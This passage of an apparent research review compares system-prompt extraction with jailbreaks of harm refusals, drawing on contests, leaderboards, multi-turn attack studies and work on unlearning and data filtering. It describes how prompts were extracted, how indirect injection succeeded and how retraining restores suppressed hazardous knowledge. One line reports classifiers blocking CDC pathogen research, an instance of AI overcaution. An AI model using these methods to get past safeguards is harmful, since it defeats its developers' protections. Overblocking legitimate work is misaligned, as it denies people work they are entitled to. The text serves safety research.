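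The real prompts were available because others had unpacked the software Anthropic distributes to users. JustAsk's version of the prompt for the subagent that explores a user's files had a similarity of 0.94 to the real one. The wording differed, but both contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. A model that invented its instructions would be very unlikely to get such specific rules right.

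This result confirms that models can describe their system prompts accurately, but not that all 41 extractions were accurate. The accounts from Claude Code's agents had consistency scores of 0.90 to 0.95, while more than half of the 41 models scored below 0.85. Claude Code also certainly had system prompts, and Zheng and colleagues say it did not explicitly enforce their confidentiality. The result is therefore better evidence that a model's account can be accurate than that a model will reveal what its developer has told it to protect.

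Other checks gave mixed results. The prompt JustAsk recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to one xAI had published, though the model could have learned the published prompt in training. Two programming tools with public source code offer a cleaner comparison. JustAsk's similarity score was 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI but only 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI.

Zheng and colleagues also tested defenses on system prompts they wrote themselves. They gave four models either no protection, a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, or a longer instruction that described known extraction tactics and how to respond to them. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the true prompt.

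| Model | No protection | Plain instruction | Attack-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the plain instruction reduced similarity by 6.0% and the attack-aware one by 18.4%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the plain instruction made the extracted text slightly more accurate, although a change that small could easily be noise. The attack-aware instruction described the attacker's tactics, so it may work less well against other tactics.

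The researchers conclude that no defense gave complete protection, since every score stayed above 0.5. That conclusion needs a baseline, because system prompts for ordinary assistants have a lot in common and a guess might also score well above zero. Without knowing what a guess would score, it is hard to tell whether 0.587 means that the model leaked half of its instructions or almost nothing specific. The Nevan audit avoided this problem by using a random code.

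In another test with a known prompt, most of the measured leak came from asking directly. An agent that asked Claude Sonnet 4 for its prompt without any special tactics reached a similarity of about 0.80, and more attempts did not improve the result. JustAsk, which uses more elaborate tactics, scored 0.76 with three attempts, 0.87 with five and 0.89 with ten, so its tactics added a little once it had enough attempts.

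### A book and a prompt compared

These studies suggest that system prompts are easier to extract than books. A model can recite a novel only if it has memorized tens of thousands of words in order, which usually takes heavy repetition in the training data. The attacker then has to keep it reciting the text through dozens or hundreds of replies. A system prompt, by contrast, is already complete in the context window and may be short enough to fit in a single answer. The prompt of Claude Code's main agent, for example, was only 1,707 tokens long.

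But the studies' percentages can't measure the size of the gap because their standards are so different. Near-verbatim recall counts only passages of at least 100 words. JustAsk accepts a paraphrase, and its 100% would have fallen to about 2% if it had required exact wording. If the book study had looked only for similar meaning, GPT-4.1's invented scene from *A Game of Thrones* might have counted as a success.

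Each standard suits its subject fairly well. A paraphrase of a novel doesn't reveal the memorized text, whereas a paraphrase of a system prompt can reveal a discount policy or the conditions under which a model makes an exception to its rules. But a paraphrase is also much easier to fake, so studies of system prompts need stronger checks than studies of books, and so far they mostly have weaker ones.

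A company can rewrite a leaked system prompt the same day or remove the sensitive parts, but removing a memorized novel from a model's weights is hard. The company therefore has to rely on refusals and filters to protect the novel's text for as long as the model is in use.

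## Expert attacks and public contests compared by category

Ideally, researchers would compare keeping a secret with refusing to cause harm by giving the same attackers both kinds of target under the same rules. A public contest in March and April 2025 came close to this. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

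### Secrets and harmful content under the same rules

The contest had 44 scenarios. In each one, a model ran an agent, a program that can use software tools as well as chat, though here the tools were simulated. The organizers gave each agent written rules and told participants which rule to make it break. For example, one agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. It was allowed to discuss only the current user's records, and participants had to get it to reveal another patient's. An automated judge scored the attacks quickly, and experts at AISI could review appeals.

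The table shows the average share of sessions in which an attack succeeded.

| What the attacker wanted the agent to do | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopt a harmful or unauthorized objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
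| Any of the above | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

In a direct attack, the attacker chats with the agent. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a log file. Direct attacks are closer to multi-turn extraction, because the attacker is the user and can respond to the model's output. Indirect attacks mainly test whether an agent can distinguish its instructions from the material it is working on.

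The route of the attack made more difference than the category of information. Attackers obtained confidential information 3.8 times as often through indirect attacks as through direct ones. They succeeded 1.6 times as often with confidential information as with prohibited content in direct attacks, and 1.9 times as often in indirect ones. So when the attackers and the rules were the same, models protected confidential information less well, but the gap was less than twofold. That is much smaller than the gap between a system prompt that leaks after one message and biological safeguards that hold for hours.

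Even this modest gap may not be due to the kind of information. The 44 scenarios average eleven per category, and nobody matched them for difficulty, so two or three easy ones could have produced much of the difference. The large number of attempts makes the rate for each scenario more precise, but a different set of scenarios might still have ranked the categories differently.

The prizes also gave participants a reason to look for easy targets and reuse any attack that worked, because the organizers divided $171,800 according to how many attacks succeeded, how quickly, and who first broke each target. The organizers released new scenarios in four weekly waves, so participants had more practice by the time they attacked the later ones.

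The biggest problem is the choice of content in each category. The confidential information included medical records, which a model may protect because it has learned to be careful with medical data, even without a rule to do so. The prohibited content included malicious code, scams and copyrighted text. Copyrighted text is closer to memorized training data than to hazardous knowledge, and none of the three examples involves biological or chemical weapons, where developers have put their strongest safeguards. The contest is therefore decent evidence of how well models protect secrets compared with ordinary harmful content, but it provides little evidence of how that protection compares with safeguards on bioweapons information.

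The differences between categories disappeared with enough attempts, as attackers eventually succeeded against every model on every kind of target behavior. The formula for repeated attempts would predict this for any success rate above zero. The organizers later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single query made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models the rate approached 100% within 10 to 100 queries. These attacks had already worked in the contest, so the results apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of effective attacks.

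Some attacks worked on many different targets with only the request changed. One template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B. Because the scenarios were spread over four categories, a template that works on more than half of them probably works on both secrets and harmful content. This hints that the two protections share a weakness. But their mechanisms could still differ, for instance if the attack misleads the model about its situation before either kind of refusal is triggered.

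### A second contest with a different ranking

In September 2025, the cybersecurity companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess analyzed the results for the 217 players who solved at least one in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025). On average, 82.5% of these players solved the two challenges about manipulating a model's output, compared with 74.6% for the nine about extracting data. Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that tricking a model's judgment remains easier than extracting protected content.

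The numbers only weakly support this conclusion. The solve rates listed for the nine extraction challenges actually average 72.7%. The final one required players to bypass role-based access rules to get private performance reviews, and only 34.3% solved it. Without that challenge, the average rises to 77.5%. The easiest challenge in the contest, which 98.6% solved, was also an extraction challenge. There were only two manipulation challenges to compare against, so a difference of this size could easily come from how hard the organizers happened to make each task.

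Some of it also comes from the 47 of 217 players who never opened the final challenge. Among the 170 who did, about 44% solved it.

The two contests' results also differ less than they seem to, because output manipulation here meant tasks such as getting an assistant to give a support ticket the wrong priority, not producing harmful content. The closest category in Gray Swan's contest is adopting an unauthorized objective, which succeeded in 7.0% of direct sessions, compared with 7.8% for revealing confidential information. The difference between manipulating an assistant in this way and extracting information from it was not large in either contest.

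The extraction category contains a more relevant comparison, between secrets and prohibited content. In two challenges, players had to get a model to reveal secret codes or login details, and 84.3% and 70.8% succeeded. In two others, they had to get past filters to reach prohibited or hidden content, and 64.4% and 61.6% succeeded. This ordering matches Gray Swan's contest. But there were only two challenges of each type, and some of the "hidden" content may have been closer to a secret than to a harmful answer.

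Gray Swan and HackerOne measured success differently. Gray Swan counted sessions, so every failed session lowered the rate. HackerOne counted players who succeeded at least once in ten days, so someone who failed 20 times and then succeeded counted the same as someone who succeeded immediately. Repeated attempts could therefore raise HackerOne's rates, which tends to shrink any difference between categories.

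### How long experts need

AISI measures protection by how many hours its expert testers need to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it obtains answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Getting past the earlier system's safeguards took about 10 minutes because an attack that was already public worked on it. The later system took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the testers had to develop a new attack. Davies reports that attacks on a single model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful content.

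The second comparison is more informative because it holds the model constant, so the difference can't come from one model being more capable or better trained overall.

The most important of AISI's three explanations is how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defenses. Companies have concentrated on a few kinds of misuse, and some have done far more than others. When Davies and colleagues tested recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours.

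Another explanation is that some safeguards cover only one category. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, for instance, it added protections narrowly aimed at preventing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier trained for that purpose doesn't block requests for scam emails or protect a discount code in a system prompt.

The third explanation is that some harmful requests resemble few legitimate ones. If hardly anyone has an honest reason to ask for something, a company can block it without annoying many customers. System prompts are at the other extreme. The garden shop's assistant has to discuss plants and discounts, so blocking every conversation related to the secret would make it useless.

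Protection also varies within categories. AISI found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in a category with safeguards.

General ability is a weak predictor of robustness. Using attacks from the Gray Swan contest, AISI compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but GPT-4.5, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly more robust.

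This counts against the idea that models protect biological knowledge well mainly because they recognize how dangerous it is. Better recognition of danger should also help against other harmful requests, but attacks using those requests still took about ten minutes. Greater ability can even make a system harder to protect if the model monitoring it can't interpret everything the main model can.

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough" metric. The times come from one team that tested a small number of systems, and its speed depended on which attacks it already knew. Attack time also measures how hard it is to find a method, which may then take only minutes to reuse. Seven hours of searching could therefore give an attacker a method that works for many requests.

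The published timings cover harmful requests, not secrets in system prompts, but the ten-minute figure is still a useful comparison. The automated attacker JustAsk needed only a few messages to get an account of a system prompt, and most models in the Nevan audit leaked a code in reply to a single message. Ordinary harm refusals may therefore be somewhat stronger than confidentiality instructions, but this difference looks much smaller than the one between refusals of ordinary harmful requests and refusals of biological ones. Much of the apparent advantage of harm refusals probably comes from the extra work companies have done on a few subjects.

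### Newer tests and why their figures differ

FAR.AI's tests from the summer of 2026 include newer models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. They tried these on 360 requests split evenly among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

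| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. A low cost of random search therefore understates how exposed a model is to an experienced attacker.

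The results for Grok also show protection improving in one category but not the others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number of universal combinations was similar or higher on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 at $24.

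These models usually recognized the requests as harmful. In the chemical and explosives areas, where experts had sometimes disagreed about the requests, Timm and colleagues found that every model judged almost all of them harmful and refused them without a jailbreak. So the weaker models failed because the jailbreak got them to answer requests they would otherwise have refused.

The zeros do not show that no combination works. If one combination in 500 worked on a model, a thousand random draws would still miss them all about 13% of the time, even though at least 200,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations would work. The automated judge also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers had identified, and 33% of those about biology. If it missed a third of biological successes regardless of how clear they were, a jailbreak that worked on every biological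 request would score only 67%, below the cutoff. The judge must do better than that on the clearest successes, since it did find universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but its errors may still make models look more resistant to biological requests than they are.

The leaderboard is also a limited test of multi-turn extraction. Some attacks included a follow-up message, but it didn't depend on the model's reply. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target because of their cost, although these can be especially effective against the most robust models.

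Cisco's tests did adapt to the model's replies. In *Proprietary Problems*, published in May 2026, Conley and Chang tested 15 models with about 30,000 single messages and 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The report covers many kinds of harmful request, from profanity to murder. The table gives the success rates for six of the models.

| Model | Single message | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
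| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Most of the models were more vulnerable in a conversation than to single messages, often by a wide margin. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose ninefold. But all three of Amazon's Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks. Cisco used different prompts in the two tests, so the prompts may account for some of each change.

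Constantin reported in July that success rates in Cisco's five-turn biological-weapons tests ranged from 8% to 88%. Cisco's May report, which also covers 15 models from the same five companies, gives the same range, but for harmful requests of every kind. The 88% is therefore poor evidence of how often attacks on biological safeguards succeed.

In Cisco's report, attacks that tried to extract a prompt succeeded 41.33% of the time, compared with 61.33% for requests about murder and 3.70% for bomb threats. Prompt extraction falls between the two, so the results don't separate secrets from harmful content. But each of these rates comes from 75 attacks or fewer, spread over 15 models. With 75 attacks, a measured rate of 41% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 53%, even if every attack was independent. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the system prompts of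 finished products, so it is unclear what prompt the attacks could have extracted. Cisco also deliberately chose difficult prompts in some categories, and the ranking may partly reflect that choice.

The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. It combines single-message and multi-turn attacks.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
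|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

These models resist most attempts, but not all. If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had the same independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one break after 24 attempts. Biology has a slightly higher rate than chemistry for each model. This is compatible with AISI's finding that biological safeguards were unusually strong, because AISI compared biology with harmful content in general, and companies protect chemical and biological knowledge in similar ways. Gray Swan treats data protection as a separate area of risk, so these rates don't measure how well the same models keep secrets.

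The various figures look contradictory mostly because they answer different questions.

| Tests | What the figure measures | Kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Biological misuse, with some comparisons to other harms |
| Timm and colleagues | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber |
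| Conley and Chang | Share of attacks that succeed | Many kinds of harm, and prompt extraction |
| Gray Swan | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chemical or biological misuse |

A jailbreak that works on 60% of the biological requests and on nothing else could give an attacker many answers, and it would raise the attack success rate in a test like Gray Swan's. But it would not add to FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, because it falls short of 75%. A model can therefore have no known universal jailbreak and still answer many individual requests that it should refuse. The tests also used different models, and developers had months to improve their safeguards between the tests.

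The headline figures also come from models run with different reasoning settings. In Cisco's tests, switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn attack success rate, and Timm and colleagues mostly ran models at high reasoning settings because this usually makes them harder to jailbreak. In the 2025 contest, however, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. Comparing how well models protect secrets with how well they refuse harmful requests would also require keeping the reasoning setting the same.

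### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

When a separate safeguard classifier is in place, the attacker has to get the model to answer and also get the messages and the answer past the classifier. A classifier that checks each message alone doesn't account for the conversation history that makes the model more likely to answer.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation has the same history as the model, so it can detect gradual escalation by comparing the latest request with the first one. It can also piece together a request that the attacker has split into parts, as long as all the parts are in one conversation.

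Such a classifier can make long conversations riskier for the attacker. Suppose it has a 10% chance of detecting the attack at each turn and ends the conversation when it does. The attacker would get through 5 turns 59% of the time and 20 turns 12% of the time. In practice, the chance of detection would probably grow as the attacker's aim became clearer. The attacker would have to weigh the benefit of more turns to persuade the model against the greater risk of detection.

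Usable help with a weapon is much longer than a PIN, so it gives a classifier more to recognize. Companies can also reuse a classifier for hazardous knowledge in any product, whereas each system prompt may contain a different secret. To detect a leak, a classifier would need to have access to the secret and recognize every way of hinting at it. Alternatively, it could detect extraction attempts from the user's behavior, as AdvGuard does.

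Much less public evidence is available on how well whole-conversation classifiers work against harmful requests. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by 'multi-turn' prompt attacks* (2025) quotes a proposal to train a monitoring model on multi-turn attack patterns but reports no results. Cisco also recommends controls outside the model, though it sells such a product. Timm and colleagues recommend checking inputs, the model's reasoning and its outputs, so that one layer can catch what another misses. This advice is sensible, but their experiment tested complete systems and did not test the layers separately.

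AISI's timings have the same limitation. Between 2024 and 2025, companies added better monitoring, trained models to reason about safety rules, and fixed universal jailbreaks more quickly. AISI credits all of these for the progress on biological misuse. The jump from 10 minutes to 7 hours therefore doesn't show how much a classifier contributed, or how well the model would have refused by itself.

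A company can look for patterns across an account to catch a request split among several conversations, and it can ban users it considers dangerous. Constantin reports that OpenAI banned accounts after users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Bans make repeated attempts harder than the simple formula implies, since an attacker may lose an account with each failure. But an attacker can continue by opening new accounts or moving to a model with weaker safeguards.

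Stricter classifiers also block legitimate work. According to Constantin, Claude's restrictions stopped researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. Reading the whole conversation might help a classifier recognize such researchers, but an attacker can describe the same kind of work.

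## Models from which hazardous knowledge was removed

Refusals, classifiers and account bans protect knowledge that the model still has. A model may also fail to answer because it lacks the knowledge, and an outsider can't tell which is true from one useless reply. The difference matters when an attacker keeps trying, because each attempt is another chance to get past the defense if the model has the knowledge, but can only produce another guess if it doesn't.

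Researchers have tried two ways of producing models without hazardous knowledge. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it performs badly on hazardous subjects. Data filtering removes text about those subjects from the training data so that the model never learns them.

### Unlearning hazardous biology

Most of these experiments use the multiple-choice test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its questions test knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that is close to dangerous but not dangerous itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A model that scores low probably can't help much with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model can combine the facts into a working plan.

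The same paper introduced an unlearning method called CUT, which later work usually calls RMU, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes. It acts on the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Further training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, on average over many texts:

‖*M*′(*x*) − (*M*(*x*) + *c*·*h*)‖² + *α*‖*M*′(*y*) − *M*(*y*)‖².

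*M* and *M*′ are the activations of the original and altered models at one layer, *x* is hazardous text, and *y* is ordinary text. The first term pushes the activations for *x* a distance set by *c* along *h*, a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge. The second term, weighted by *α*, penalizes any change in the activations for *y*.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
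|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, and the models lost little general knowledge. An automated jailbreak got answers from the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, that test used only one question from each subject, and the attack was a standard one that had not been adapted to unlearning.

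Human attackers did much better than automated ones. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3 8B and rewrote 43 of the biology questions as open-ended questions. Experienced attackers without technical training in biosecurity then spent 240 hours in conversation with the model. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined and 39.6 points higher than that of the best single one. It was lower than the same team's success rate against any of four other defenses on ordinary harmful requests, the lowest of which was 51.7%. The attackers must therefore have recovered answers to between 40% and 52% of the questions.

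The human attackers used more than one message in 85.7% of their successful attacks, whereas the automated attacks all used a single message. This suggests that conversation helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of human skill, because the human attackers were never limited to one message. The results are clearer evidence that the model retained hazardous knowledge. Open-ended technical questions are hard to answer by luck, and these attackers were unlikely to have supplied the answers themselves, so the model had probably kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

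Some unlearned knowledge comes back without any attack. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested another method, NPO, which trains a model to make hazardous answers less likely. A Llama 3 model treated with it scored 24.9% on the biology questions. When asked to reconsider each answer, without being told whether it was right, the model scored 47.8%. A Zephyr model treated the same way improved by less than half a percentage point. The Llama model recovered some of the missing answers even after an exchange about an unrelated subject.

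RMU held up better than NPO. Pan and Wang told the models which of their answers were wrong and prevented them from repeating those answers, leaving three options and a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. The NPO version of Llama then chose correctly 60% of the time and the RMU version 37%. Pan and Wang suspect that RMU makes a model stick to its answers instead of removing its knowledge, because the RMU version changed a wrong answer only 18% of the time when it was free to repeat it. That can't fully explain the 37%, since the model had to change its answer in that test. RMU seems to resist mild conversational pressure, but stronger tests show that it leaves the knowledge in the weights.

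### Deleted or hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true year been 1949. If *Y* is the answer, *θ* the original weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, the condition is

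*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, so the final weights must reveal nothing about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and then retaught it most of them. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help with the year of another, so if the model also recovers the remaining facts, they must have still been in the weights.

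For every method tested, including RMU, the model's accuracy on the remaining facts returned to at least 88% of its original level. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it doesn't subtract guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, random guessing would still reach 36% of that level. Even so, most of the information had survived. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning works better on facts learned in a short extra round of training than on facts from the model's main training. Studies that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

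If unlearning only hides knowledge, it may differ little from training a model to refuse. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They protected Zephyr 7B with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and separately with refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. When a model refused a question, they scored the answer option to which it assigned the highest probability. They then briefly trained each version on text unrelated to the hazardous questions.

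| Protection | WMDP biology, protected | After brief unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

The unprotected model scored 64.4%. Unrelated text can't have taught the models hazardous biology, so all three protections had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The model protected with RMU, the method designed to remove knowledge, recovered more of it than the model trained to refuse. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's full score by intervening in its activations, without changing its weights. A low score after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

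In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), too, the methods that looked best before retraining let the most hazardous knowledge return after it. One method had damaged a Zephyr model so badly that it scored only 26% on general questions. Retraining raised that score to 55% and the score on hazardous questions by 17 percentage points, so much of the apparent recovery of hazardous knowledge came from repairing the model's general ability.

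Some newer methods resist retraining better, at least when the attack is very small. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that retraining on 60 hazardous samples cut NPO's score for unlearning effectiveness from 0.74 to 0.37, while a version hardened against retraining still scored 0.64.

### Keeping the knowledge out of training

Filtering is harder to test than unlearning because it requires training a model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To find text to remove, they compiled 6,178 technical terms from papers related to the WMDP biology questions. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version differed only in a short final stage, where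 a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering would have added less than 1% to the training compute even if a classifier had reviewed every flagged document in both stages.

The researchers also had to fix the benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the model rate each possible answer separately, so that it couldn't compare them.

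| Training data | Hazardous questions, multiple choice | Hazardous questions, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to roughly the level of guessing when they rated each answer separately. Their multiple-choice scores stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, either because the models could still spot plausible options or because some relevant knowledge remained.

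Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% without filtering, and showed no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, which is correct only for the margin above guessing, and two-thirds of that margin remained.

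Their study also shows how hard it is to choose a filter. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The artificial documents were apparently a poor guide to real hazardous text.

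### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology by training them on relevant papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards generally fail within a few hundred steps.

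Another of their tests better distinguishes absent knowledge from hidden knowledge, because training on unrelated text can restore hidden knowledge but can't supply facts that a model never learned. They trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous questions, much as Łucki and colleagues had done with unlearned models. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change, while models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations for harmful text, quickly regained their knowledge.

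In absolute terms, however, the retraining is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. They also experimented on models trained on protein sequences instead of language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected other tasks. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, with 3 billion parameters.

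O'Brien and colleagues reply that getting the text could be a bigger obstacle than getting the computing power. The WMDP material was expensive to produce even though it is relatively harmless, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

Filtering can also be combined with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to undo this protection as to undo filtering alone.

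All of these attacks require changing the model's weights. Someone who can only chat with a product can't do that, so the attacks matter most for models that anyone can download.

### Why absence defeats persistence

A conversation can't extract knowledge that a model lacks, just as prompting can't extract an email that the model never memorized. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and the model can narrow each one down to four equally likely possibilities. It will get all ten right about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), and the attacker can't tell which attempt was right. A model that knows the procedure could give every step correctly after a single successful jailbreak.

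This conclusion is partly an inference, because neither filtering study tested long conversations. O'Brien and colleagues tested models without chat training on single questions. An attacker in a conversation could also supply some of the missing facts and ask the model to work out the rest.

They did test what happens when the attacker supplies the facts. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

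Filtering training data changes only what a model's weights contain, so it doesn't protect a system prompt, which the model reads in its context. The garden shop's discount code was probably never in the training data, but the assistant can still reveal it. The closest equivalent to filtering is to keep the code out of the prompt and store it in the checkout software, but a developer can't remove instructions the model needs.

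Filtering the training data to remove examples of people revealing secrets would not necessarily help either. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered out harmful and toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behavior. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Repeating text from the context window is a general ability that a model needs for almost any task, so it is probably a poor target for filtering.

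### Objections to removing knowledge

One objection is that a capable model could work out hazardous facts from ordinary science. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the documents researchers usually remove contain the answers to the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, fewer than half of the correct answers shared even one distinctive word with those documents. For biology, 93% did, but many matches were coincidental. Removing the documents would therefore leave other sources for many of the answers. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers do not yet know when models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless text.

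The results so far are somewhat reassuring. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed far more than the WMDP documents, and models trained on the remaining data did no better than guessing on one test. If larger models could easily fill the gaps by reasoning, filtering should matter less as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that it mattered more with proteins, and they cite similar results for small language models. But their tasks mostly measure learned patterns rather than multi-step reasoning, and all of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

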